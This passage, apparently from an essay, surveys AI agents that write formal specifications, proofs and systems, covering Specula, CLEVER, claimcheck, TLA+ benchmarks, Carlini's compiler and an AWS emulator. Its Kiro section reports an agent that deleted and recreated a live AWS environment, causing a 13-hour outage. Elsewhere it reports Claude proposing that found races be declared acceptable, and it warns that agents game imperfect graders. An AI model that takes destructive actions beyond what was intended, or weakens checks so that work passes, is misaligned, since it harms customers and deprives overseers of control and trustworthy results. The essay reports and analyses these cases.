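When an invariant fails, the agents have to decide whether the code or the invariant is wrong. They revised invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. The hardest case was another SONiC module, which manages a link with two gateways. The agents proposed that the gateways should never both be on standby, which would leave neither carrying traffic. TLC found a state in which both were on standby for a legitimate reason, then found another after the agents revised the invariant. The exceptions included the moment when one gateway hands over to the other and a degraded mode in which neither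 can take over. The agents needed four revisions to get the invariant right.

An engineer new to the system would probably have gone through the same process. But each revision allows more of what the code already does, so a real bug could end up in the specification as another exception. Cheng and colleagues require strong evidence for every revision, but when that evidence is a comment or a test, the programmer who made the mistake may have written it.

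### Liveness

Of the invariants Specula generated, 99.1% were safety properties. For liveness, it relies mostly on TLC to detect deadlocks, states in which no further step is possible. Deadlock detection would not catch the HashiCorp Raft bug in which a leader sends the same snapshot forever, because the system can always take another step. Specula checks full liveness properties only for the few formal models small enough for TLC to explore completely.

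The agents can sometimes get around this by replacing a liveness property with a safety property. For libgomp, they required any task that wakes a thread to set the pending flag, instead of requiring every thread to eventually finish. TLC can check this rule step by step. This approach works well once someone understands the mechanism that could cause a hang. It would be much harder to use for an overload like the collapse of EC2's lease manager.

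### Properties that leave no trace

Some requirements leave no evidence in the code because its programmers never thought of them. If IronFleet's programmers had forgotten about duplicate requests, the code would have contained no check from which to infer the rule. Lim's article lists several assumptions that the Raft paper leaves implicit, including that a machine can match each response to the request that caused it. Programmers who send messages over UDP may not realise that they need to provide this matching, and code written without it contains no sign that it is missing.

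An agent may know such a rule from elsewhere. According to the project page by specula-org, Specula's agents compare the code with a reference paper and with similar systems, if there are any. *Specula Case Studies*, also by specula-org, provides a folder where people can put each system's original paper or invariants in plain English, "to guide spec generation". Some of the case studies therefore started with more than the code. For software without a reference paper, such as DynamoDB's DNS automation, engineers would have to supply any rule that the code did not suggest.

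Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the invariants may not cover every property a system should have, and that bugs can go undetected as a result. The agents handle mistakes by accepting imperfect invariants at first and correcting them as violations reveal more about the system. But a missing invariant never produces a violation, so this process can't correct the omission. After Cherny's results prompted claims that formal methods would solve the problems of AI-written software, Wayne (2026) made the same point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, that people need to have a property before they can verify it.

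### Other agents, and proofs instead of searches

Other projects suggest that the basic approach does not depend on one team. *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a tool that received only traces from a small program using Etcd. The tool wrote a formal model, proposed a safety invariant and found a violation that matched an open Etcd bug report. The report was filed after the training cutoff of the tool's language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model could not have memorised it. This is a single success, but it avoids the main problem with Specula's 42 known bugs, which Specula's model may have seen in training.

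Another team used an agent based on OpenAI's Codex to write specifications for pKVM, the software that isolates virtual machines on Android. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) reports that the agent found four previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt memory. The agent wrote the specifications in C, the language of pKVM, and built on a framework that people had already designed. In November, Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) described using AI and TLA+ on the Raft libraries from Etcd and HashiCorp.

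All the TLA+ projects depend on their tools. Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, reports that people were still finding serious bugs in TLC in early 2026. Specula is partly protected, because its agents would fail to reproduce a false violation. But if TLC wrongly skipped a state, the agents would have no violation to reproduce.

TLC also checks only small instances, such as three servers. A proof can cover any number of servers, and agents have started to write proofs too. *TLAPS-Bench*, by a team that includes members of the Specula project, collects 265 properties from 95 TLA+ specifications. The best language model proved 31 of the 70 hardest (44.3%), according to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026). The software around the agents includes safeguards against cheating. The specifications that agents have proved with it include one for TLC's own queue for storing states on disk,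 according to *TLAPS-Bench* (2026).

Such a proof usually needs an inductive invariant, which holds at the start, stays true after every possible step and implies the property. Mutual exclusion for the spinlock is not inductive by itself. If thread A has the lock but `lock_state` is wrongly FALSE, mutual exclusion still holds because only one thread has the lock, but thread B can then take it too. The invariant must also include the condition that `lock_state` is TRUE exactly when some thread has the lock, which rules out this state.

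An agent can find this addition by trial and error, because the prover rejects an inductive invariant that is too weak. The agent has no comparable way to discover that mutual exclusion should be on the list of properties.

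## From what people want to a formal statement: PDF and the audited benchmarks

Specula can infer a rule from one part of a program and check the rest against it. The PDF format offers far more to infer from: a well-maintained standard, a huge number of files, and many programs that read them. Yet Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* concludes that writing a precise and coherent formal specification of PDF seems impossible today.

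Galois is a research company that specialises in proof technology, so this complaint comes from people who value formal methods. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) lists some of the company's work, including proofs for AWS's cryptographic code and drone controllers built on seL4, a verified microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system).

### Files that break the standard

If a PDF file does not open, people tend to blame the program that reads it, even when the program that created it caused the error. Every PDF reader therefore tries to repair faulty files, and each does so slightly differently. If a file gives its page count as three but contains four pages, one reader might show three and another four. The standard would not determine which reader is right, because the file breaks it.

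Such files are common. In a large collection, Galois could identify some files as good and some as malicious, but could not classify the majority. A specification that rejected every doubtful file would exclude much of what people use, while one that accepted them would have to choose between the readers' different repairs.

Galois spent several years formalising PDF in SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. It worked closely with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and built a new language for the purpose. The resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor defined what they should do.

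This is strong evidence that people do not agree on what a PDF reader should do, but weaker evidence that nobody could write a specification. A standards body could choose one repair for each kind of mistake and persuade developers of PDF readers to adopt it. The HTML standard similarly prescribes how browsers must interpret malformed web pages. But reaching such an agreement takes years of negotiation, and better proof tools or language models cannot replace it.

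### Five traits

Galois distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. GCC is a widely used compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Proving it correct would be expensive, but researchers have already verified a smaller compiler called CompCert. Proving a web browser correct would be difficult, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

According to Galois, the most useful formal specifications often have five traits:

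- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- People or tools can reason about the specification instead of the system.
- The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Designers and users agree that the system should match the specification.
- The specification changes little when the system does.

A compiler has all five. It takes in source code and produces machine code, which must behave as the source program does according to the definitions of the two languages. Everyone who uses a compiler wants this property, and a new optimisation does not change it. A microkernel similarly offers a small set of operations to the programs that run on it. Galois adds cryptographic libraries and parsers (programs that read structured input) to the list. It also points out that these systems are easy to specify only because of half a century of work on specification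 tools.

Most systems lack these traits. When Galois asks clients for a specification, some produce two slides and others a 7,000-page requirements document. If Galois finds that the system contradicts the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. Writing a new specification together is also slow, because each question about what the system may do leads to further situations that the client has never considered.

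Galois gives two reasons for this. Engineers can build and maintain a system without the complete view that a formal specification requires, and informal documents help them even when they are vague or partly wrong. Systems also grow by small additions, so even one with a clear original design ends up with behaviour that the design didn't cover. Galois expects that once AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because even an AI such as Claude can't tell them what to want.

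### Specifying only part of a system

The best reply is that a specification does not have to cover everything. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* makes this argument about the verified compiler CompCert, which usually runs on an unverified operating system and processor. The proof still removed the largest source of trouble, bugs in the compiler itself, and extensive testing found CompCert much more reliable than GCC.

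A compiler is one of Galois's easy cases, though, so CompCert does not show that a messier system has a part worth specifying. The DynamoDB outage is better evidence, because in a suitable formal model, the single requirement that DynamoDB's name must always have an address would have been enough to expose the race. Similarly, whatever a PDF reader shows for a faulty file, it must never let that file corrupt its memory.

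Galois accepts much of this, including that most systems obey some formal specification in their core. It describes an ordinary test case as a limited, partial specification that is immediately useful. Its argument is strongest against the hope of completely specifying a system like a browser. The engineer still has to choose which partial requirements matter and judge everything else some other way.

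### Too weak and too strong

Even when people write down what they want in English, the formal version can mean something different. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. This specification is too weak, meaning it allows results nobody wants. A specification is too strong if it forbids correct results.

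Both mistakes turned up in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The problems come from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. For each one, a language model reads an English description, writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification. The model must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification.

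In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on CLEVER. The audit flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications at least once as flawed. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

| Error in the reference specification | Problems |
|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then", or similar misuse of a condition | 15 |
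| Missing brackets | 12 |
| A "for all" that includes inputs for which the statement cannot hold | 7 |
| Other pitfalls of Lean, such as subtraction that stops at zero | 16 |
| Wrong meaning | 21 |
| Missing or excessive constraint | 10 |
| Missing special case | 4 |

The numbers add up to 85 because five problems had two kinds of error.

The reference specification for problem 72 is too weak. The program must decide whether an object will fly. The object flies if a list of numbers reads the same in both directions and its sum does not exceed a limit. The specification requires the list to meet both conditions if the answer is "true", but it does not require the answer to be "true" whenever the list meets them. A program that always answers "false" therefore satisfies it.

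Problem 71 has one that is too strong. The program must calculate the area of a triangle from its sides and round it to two decimal places. The reference compares the square of the result with the square of the exact area and allows a difference of 0.0001. For sides of 4, 5 and 8, the exact area is about 8.1815, so the correct answer is 8.18. The reference rejects this answer because 8.18² is 66.9124 and the square of the exact area is 66.9375, a difference of about 0.025.

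The most common encoding error can make a specification impossible to satisfy. In problem 44, which is to convert a number to another base, the reference requires both that the base is valid and that the output is correct. No program can satisfy this for base 0, because a program does not control its input. The reference should require a correct output only if the base is valid.

### What a proof reveals about its specification

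An agent that tries to prove a program correct will usually notice an impossible specification, because the proof cannot succeed, but it has much less reason to notice a weak one. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 flawed entries whose errors made the specification weaker, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed entries. (One of these 81 entries had a faulty helper function and a sound specification.) IronFleet's missing exactly-once guarantee was a weakness of this kind.

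Comparing two independently written specifications exposed many errors that a proof about a program had missed. When Claude could not prove its own specification equivalent to the reference, it looked for an input on which they differed. The other two agents, whose results did not contribute to the final list, together identified 77 of the 81 flawed entries. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because an agent that had memorised the references would have reproduced their errors.

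The agents' own specifications were much better than CLEVER's scoring suggests. Over three runs, Claude wrote at least one valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems, or 98.8%. Over two runs each, GPT-5.4 did so for 150 and Kimi for 140. The agents judged validity themselves, though the researchers inspected Claude's results. For the 80 problems whose references and helper functions were sound, Claude proved 65 of its specifications equivalent to the reference and judged 78 valid. Its true success rate on those problems is therefore probably between 81% and 98%.

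Part of that gap comes from ambiguous English. In 13 problems, the reference was sound but none of Claude's specifications matched it. Problem 32 asks for a root of a polynomial, a value where it equals zero. The description did not mention approximation, and every generated specification required an exact root, but the reference accepted an approximate one. The benchmark also required the answer to be a fraction, and x³ + 2 has no such root, so no program could satisfy the literal reading.

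Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of the problems where it had not yet written a specification that matched the reference. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference. A language model can list possible meanings, but somebody still has to say which one was intended, and the list may not include it.

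### The same exercises, with a score of 28%

Another study of HumanEval gives a much less favourable impression. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six language models write specifications in Rocq, the proof tool formerly called Coq, for all 164 problems. Because equivalence proofs are hard to complete even when two specifications agree, the researchers instead tested each specification on examples, with an average of 756 correct input-output pairs and 10 incorrect ones per problem.

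One problem, `sort_third`, asks for the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on to be sorted while the others stay where they are. The human-written specification has three conditions: the output contains the same elements as the input, the other positions do not change, and the chosen positions are in order. Without the first condition, the specification would allow the output 0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0 for the input 2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 10. Checking a specification against an incorrect output like this can reveal that the condition is missing.

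A language model had to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted every correct example. If it could also prove that the specification accepted an incorrect one, the specification failed. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems (28%). GPT-5 passed on 15% and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 1%.

These scores reflect the prover's ability as much as the quality of the specifications. When Yang and colleagues gave the same prover their own carefully reviewed specifications, it could confirm all the correct examples for only 50 of the 164, or 30%. A perfect set of specifications might therefore not have scored much higher than Gemini's. Many specifications also failed because they were not valid Rocq, including 22% of Gemini's.

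The test could also miss weak specifications. A language model first judged whether a specification accepted each incorrect example, and the test attempted a proof only if the answer was yes. Every specification that accepted all the correct examples also passed this stage. Yang and colleagues take that as a sign of precision, but some may have had gaps that the model overlooked.

The newer agents were stronger and had tools for correcting their Lean code, but the studies also measured success differently. The difference between 28% and 98.8% therefore does not mean that language models became three times better at specification.

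### Translating back into English

CLEVER needs a reference specification for every problem, and an engineer with a new requirement does not have one. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, needs only the English requirement and the formal statement. One language model translates the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement. Another compares that translation with the requirement, without seeing the formal statement.

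In one test, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The formal statement is:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The range on the left stops before the last element, so this removes the last element instead of the first. The blind translation says that `c` contains every element except the last, and the comparison reveals the mistake. A model that had just read "remove the front element" might have interpreted the formula that way and missed the error in the index.

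Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. Of these, 362 use small contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and 2,872 use statements of competition mathematics in the proof tools Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Most of the mismatches come from deliberately damaging one side of a correct pair. About a third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, so a model cannot succeed just by noticing that someone has edited the formal statement. All 182 faulty Dafny examples still pass the verifier.

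The scores below average two rates, the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs detected. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

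Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. It detected 94.5% of unfaithful Dafny contracts, only slightly more than the 92.3% detected by the single model that had the list. For Lean, its detection rate was lower, at 88.4% compared with 95.9%. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong specification might prefer the single model for Lean.

Hiding the requirement from the translator seems to help. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, detection rates fell by 6 to 9 points. But stronger language models need the technique less. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91% and 95% when it saw both texts, and a version of claimcheck in which the judge also saw the formal statement added at most 4 points. Parts of the benchmark are also easy, because most of the unfaithful statements in Isabelle and Rocq are plain negations of the correct ones.

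### From small programs to systems

CLEVER, the Rocq study and claimcheck all concern short statements, mostly about one function or one theorem. Their success rates do not carry over to whole systems. A HumanEval exercise has a short description and a single input and output. Its specification needs no fault model and no decision about which steps are atomic or which parts of a large program to leave out.

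The kinds of error do carry over. In the invariant for the DynamoDB outage, replacing "implies" with "and" gives

```
current_plan > 0 /\ ~plan_deleted[current_plan]
```

This is false in the initial state, when there is no active plan, so a model checker would report the mistake immediately. It would report nothing if an invariant were too weak, so model checking, like proof, does not catch that kind of mistake.

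A method like claimcheck could also help with individual invariants of a large system. For example, the comment above Specula's formula for Etcd mentions a majority of the servers, but a translator that had not read the comment would have had no reason to mention one. However, Amster and colleagues did not test TLA+, and they note that their results do not cover formal texts too long to read in one pass.

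*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole task, from English to a complete TLA+ specification. The dataset contains 205 public specifications, with their English comments used as the descriptions. Most were used as examples or for tuning, and only 26 were in the final test. These 26 range from distributed protocols to puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi.

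The 25 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, got no chance to correct their errors. With three worked examples in the prompt, 26.6% of their attempts were valid TLA+. When the prompt also included instructions that went through the parts of a specification, 24.9% were valid and 8.6% passed TLC. No attempts passed with three other ways of prompting, but nearly all of those failures came from problems with the test set-up, so they provide little evidence about the models.

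Five proprietary models did better on syntax. GPT-5 wrote valid TLA+ for all 26 descriptions, but only 7 of its specifications passed TLC. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 24 valid specifications, and 3 of them passed. These models date from 2025. Agents that can run TLC and fix their mistakes do much better, as Specula's results on code show.

The study's summary equates passing TLC with behaving correctly. This is too generous, because a formal model in which almost nothing happens can also pass. The test may also be too harsh, because some specifications have so few comments that the English may not contain enough information to reconstruct them.

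Names can also cause failures that have little to do with meaning. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, 2026) used a larger collection of 403 specifications that had passed TLC. The strongest language model wrote a correct specification 16% of the time from the description alone, and 26% of the time when also given the names the checker expected. Open-weight models scored at most 1%.

### Protocol standards

Results are better when the English is detailed and the language model gets feedback as it works. *RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from RFCs, the documents that define internet protocols. The system reads an RFC in segments and builds a formal model in three passes, which extract the states, the steps between them and the invariants. Software checks each addition and rejects, for example, a step that leads to an undefined state. The software then converts the formal model to TLA+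 and runs TLC, and the language model can use TLC's errors to make corrections.

Ding and colleagues tested the system on 14 RFCs, which were between 47,000 and 746,000 characters long. It produced a formal model in 36 of 42 runs. To test whether the invariants were strong enough, the researchers inserted 84 flaws, and the system detected 69. It also detected 16 of 18 flaws in three invented protocols, which the language model could not have memorised. This is good evidence that the generated invariants are not empty, but it does not show that they include every important requirement, because the researchers chose which flaws to insert.

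As with CLEVER, some of the human-made references were wrong. One, for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use, omitted a step that is in the RFC. The step applies when a computer has sent a message called FIN to close a connection, and the reply contains both an acknowledgement and the other computer's own FIN. The first computer should then go straight to a state called TIME-WAIT. Another reference, for a protocol that distributes news articles, required commands to follow a fixed sequence, although the protocol's RFC allows them in any order.

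In both cases, Ding and colleagues could consult the RFC to settle the question, but the engineers who modelled DynamoDB's DNS automation after the outage had no comparable standard.

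## Delegating construction and operation to AI agents

Engineers have handed whole systems to AI agents without complete specifications. In late 2025 and early 2026, a Microsoft engineer had agents write a replication library like IronFleet's, an Anthropic researcher had them write a compiler, and engineers at AWS reportedly let one repair a running service. They had very different ways of checking whether the result was correct.

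### A consensus library with contracts

Most major services on Microsoft's Azure cloud rely on the Replicated State Library, which uses MultiPaxos to keep copies of data in agreement. The library is more than a decade old and makes poor use of newer hardware. *Learnings from 100K Lines of Rust with AI* (Cheng Huang, 2025) describes writing a replacement with agents, mainly Claude Code and Codex. In about six weeks, the agents produced over 130,000 lines of Rust, more than 65% of which were tests. About three weeks of tuning then raised the speed from 23,000 to 300,000 operations per second on one laptop. The IronFleet team took far longer to build its system but also produced proofs.

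Huang had a good starting point. Jay Lorch of Microsoft Research had written a design that simplified the parts of MultiPaxos, and the old library determined which features the new one needed. For later features, Huang had an AI tool draft a few user stories (short descriptions of what a user needs) with criteria for accepting the work. The tool then reviewed its own draft and suggested missing stories. Huang spent most of the time on this step.

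One of the tool's questions concerned replacing the group of machines that vote. MultiPaxos numbers the positions in its log, called slots, and the tool asked at which slot the new group should take over. It offered four answers:

- the slot directly after the old group's last one
- any later slot that the operator chooses
- the next multiple of 1,000
- the old group's last slot, which both groups would share

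The tool recommended starting directly after the last slot, so that every slot would belong to some group. Letting two groups share a slot is dangerous. Suppose machines A, B and C hand over to C, D and E, and both groups can decide slot 100. A and B are a majority of the old group, and D and E are a majority of the new one, so the two pairs could put different commands in that slot. Two majorities are guaranteed to overlap only if they come from the same group. Huang had to understand the protocol to choose an option, even though he could answer by typing one letter.

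For the code itself, Huang relied on contracts, which specify what must be true before and after a function runs. Language models wrote the contracts, and Huang reviewed and refined them. The function that handles a leader's request to accept a command has 16. Each request carries a ballot number, which works much like a term in Raft, and a machine that has promised to follow ballot 8 must refuse a request from ballot 7. Contracts for this rule might look like this (the wording is not Huang's):

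```
ensures promised_after >= promised_before
ensures accepted => ballot >= promised_before
```

During testing, the program checks the contracts whenever the function runs and stops if one fails. The agents also turned contracts into tests, including some that call the function with many random inputs. One AI-written contract exposed a violation of Paxos safety in the AI-written code. Checking one text by a language model against another can therefore reveal some errors, as the inconsistencies that Specula found in human code also suggest.

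But a contract like the ones above covers only a single call on a single machine. Suppose a machine promises to follow ballot 8, crashes before saving the promise, and restarts with its promise at 0. It then breaks the original promise by accepting a request from ballot 7. Both contracts hold in every call, because neither compares the promise with its value before the crash. To catch this, someone has to write a requirement that spans the restart, and a test has to crash the machine at the right moment.

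Huang's 1,300 tests include runs with several machines and injected failures. They could catch such a bug, but they cover only the orderings that happen to occur. One component, a storage log, came with a proof from an earlier project. Huang describes no proof or model checking of the library as a whole and reports no use in production. In December 2025, the library still lacked support for a fast networking technology, which was one of the three reasons for replacing the old library.

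### A C compiler with GCC as the oracle

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini gave 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents a much shorter description. They had to write an optimising C compiler from scratch, without outside libraries. It had to be compatible with GCC, support several types of processor and compile the Linux kernel. Carlini also specified a few aspects of the internal design, but not how to implement them. The agents decided for themselves what to work on next. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file naming it, and if another agent tried to claim the same task, the version control system Git forced it to pick a different one.

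Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in Rust for just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

A short description was enough because most of the specification already existed. Galois considers compilers easy to specify, and people had been collecting test programs for C compilers for decades. Carlini still put most of the effort into tests and other feedback for the agents. Carlini warns that Claude will solve the wrong problem if the program that judges its work is not nearly perfect.

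The test suites contained many separate failures, so each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single huge task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini used GCC as an oracle to divide the work. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were not at fault. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If one file among 1,024 were faulty, halving the candidates each time would find it in 10 builds. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those required an additional technique.

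This method required knowing only that the kernel works when GCC compiles it, so nobody had to specify what any of the kernel's files should do.

The compiler had several shortcomings. When a PC starts Linux, it first runs 16-bit code that has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version of this code took more than 60, so the agents had the compiler call GCC for that part. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler, but the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. A test that checks only a program's output doesn't detect slowness. New features also kept breaking old ones until Carlini added stricter checks on every change. Later language models may do better on all of these points.

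Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never verified themselves. Carlini writes that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) summarises Lattner's view that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

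The compiler inspired a project at Amazon in which people checked even less of the code. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a program that imitates AWS services on a developer's own computer. Agents wrote all of the code, and Goldberg's team reviewed none of it. Goldberg had concluded from Carlini's experiment that agents could build a system by themselves if they had a clear specification and a reference implementation. AWS's published descriptions of its interfaces could serve as the specification, and AWS itself as the reference implementation.

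The agents wrote tests, corrected them until they passed against the real AWS, and then built an imitation that passed the same tests. They had a passable version of one service, a message queue, after 15 minutes and the rest of AWS after a weekend. The imitation had obvious gaps, and Goldberg writes that turning it into a product for customers took serious engineering effort.

The agents change each test until AWS passes, so the tests always match AWS's behaviour. That suits an emulator, whose purpose is to behave like the original. But the procedure could not have revealed the long fork in Amazon's PostgreSQL service as a bug, because whatever AWS does counts as correct. It also requires that somebody has already built the system.

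### Kiro and the deleted environment

An agent that operates a live service can do damage before anyone can test its work. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported such a case at AWS, citing four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, the agent that Goldberg later used, change a system that shows customers their AWS spending. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

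Amazon confirms that its Cost Explorer service was interrupted in one of 39 regions that month, and says no customers inquired about it. It attributes the event to "misconfigured access controls", not to AI. Amazon does not say in its public reply what Kiro did, so the account of the deletion comes only from the newspaper's sources. The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving AI, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon. There is too little information about it to judge.

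None of these accounts gives the instruction that the engineers gave Kiro. If it described only the state they wanted to end up with, deleting and recreating the environment may have been a reasonable way to get there. In TLA+, the difference between that instruction and what they presumably wanted is small:

```
Repaired  == <>[]fixed
Available == []online
```

`Repaired` requires that the problem stays fixed from some point on, which a rebuilt environment can satisfy. `Available` requires the service to be online at every moment, including during the repair, so deleting the environment violates it. Someone who works on the service every day might take `Available` for granted and not think to write it down. DynamoDB's DNS automation, which was conventional software, had made a similar mistake two months earlier.

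Amazon's explanation concerns permissions, which specify what an agent may do, whatever its goal. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

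The two accounts are compatible. The permissions were too broad, and the agent used them in a way nobody intended. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and it is true that any tool or person could have been given overly broad permissions. But a script carries out only the steps its author wrote, while an agent chooses its own. An agent's permissions therefore have to exclude every harmful step it might choose, and somebody has to think of those steps beforehand.

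Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Rejecting a proposed deletion is much easier than listing every forbidden action in advance, but the reviewer still has to know that customers are using the environment.

### Cheap proofs and scarce reviewers

Proofs could do some of the work that Huang left to contracts and tests, but until recently they cost too much for most software. In 2009, the verified microkernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C. Its proof had 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work per line of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that for most systems the bugs would cost less than the proof.

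Kleppmann expects language models to change this. It does no harm if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Programmers could then ask an AI for code and a proof that the code meets its specification. They would no longer need to read the code, just as they do not read the machine code that a compiler produces. People would still have to define the specification and make sure it captures what they care about.

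The part of this prediction about cost is coming true. Milnes (2026), in *APAS-VERUS*, reports using AI to write all 121 variants of the algorithms in a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and then verifying them with Verus, a proof tool for Rust. But textbook algorithms have short and familiar specifications, so this work doesn't test how well people can write specifications, the task Kleppmann leaves to them.

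Even a short specification needs careful review, as IronFleet's missing exactly-once guarantee showed. Kleppmann acknowledges that reading and writing specifications takes expertise and careful thought, but considers it vastly easier than writing proofs by hand.

*The Specification Spectrum*, however, argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often harder and takes longer to write than the application. Programmers who write their own code also work out a specification in their heads as they go, so they have to do that thinking separately if an agent writes the code.

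*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in a computer science magazine, makes a similar argument. It estimates that 8 to 10 specifications of basic components, such as databases and operating systems, would take 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 each. Much of the work is social, because people with different interests have to agree on what the component should do. Many projects could share the work of specifying a database, whereas the rules for DynamoDB's DNS automation are useful mainly to the team that runs it.

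Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs like the one for seL4. If reviewing a specification required the same people, making proofs easier to produce would just move the bottleneck from writing proofs to reviewing specifications. Whether it requires them depends on what makes the review hard.

Unfamiliar notation is becoming less of an obstacle. *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, mid-2025) found that Claude 3.7 could explain traces of more than 20 steps and translate precisely worded English properties into TLA+. Tools like claimcheck translate formulas into English, so an engineer who has never learned TLA+ can get a fairly reliable account of what a formula requires.

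Knowledge of the system is harder to replace. In the same trial, most of the properties that Claude proposed by itself were trivial or too close to the code. When the model checker found a race, Claude often suggested declaring it acceptable or adding an assumption that races do not happen. Agents have improved greatly since then, and Specula's propose invariants that expose real bugs, at a median cost of $57 per system. But some races are acceptable, and a reviewer has to know which ones the team has decided to tolerate. DynamoDB's engineers, for example, had accepted the occasional return of an old plan.

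The objection therefore applies much more to knowledge of the system than to knowledge of formal languages. This still helps Kleppmann's argument, because many more people understand their own systems than can write proofs in Isabelle. They also don't have to specify everything, as long as somebody still reads or tests the code for the rest. If nobody does, the code can do anything the specification doesn't rule out, such as run out of memory, as Verdi's leader did.

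### A theorem whose statement was settled

AI can already write very long proofs when the statement is settled in advance. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP that Claude had written, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. Leslie Valiant had posed the conjecture in 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

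determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The permanent and the determinant of a table with n rows are each a sum of n! products. Every product takes one number from each row and each column, and the determinant subtracts half of the products instead of adding them. With 20 rows there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has shortcuts, so the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n³ or n⁴. The theorem is that the permanent has no such shortcut.

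Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the exact bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c greater than zero, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3), which grows without limit as n increases, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, such as n¹⁰⁰. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

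*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude's proof fills 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI's proof has 440,000 lines of Lean. A mathematician can find out what either proof establishes by reading only the theorem statement and the definitions it uses.

That reading is still necessary. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, points out that Lean checks every step but cannot check whether the theorem written in Lean is the one in the paper. Somebody might have left out a premise or changed a definition. Even this short statement about the permanent would be false if it covered every number system. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and can be computed with the same shortcuts. Mathematicians have to use a different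 polynomial for that case.

They knew about this exception long before any AI attempted the proof, because they had worked with the same definitions for decades. They can also compare two formal versions of the result, from two companies, as Sosso and colleagues compared specifications of small programs.

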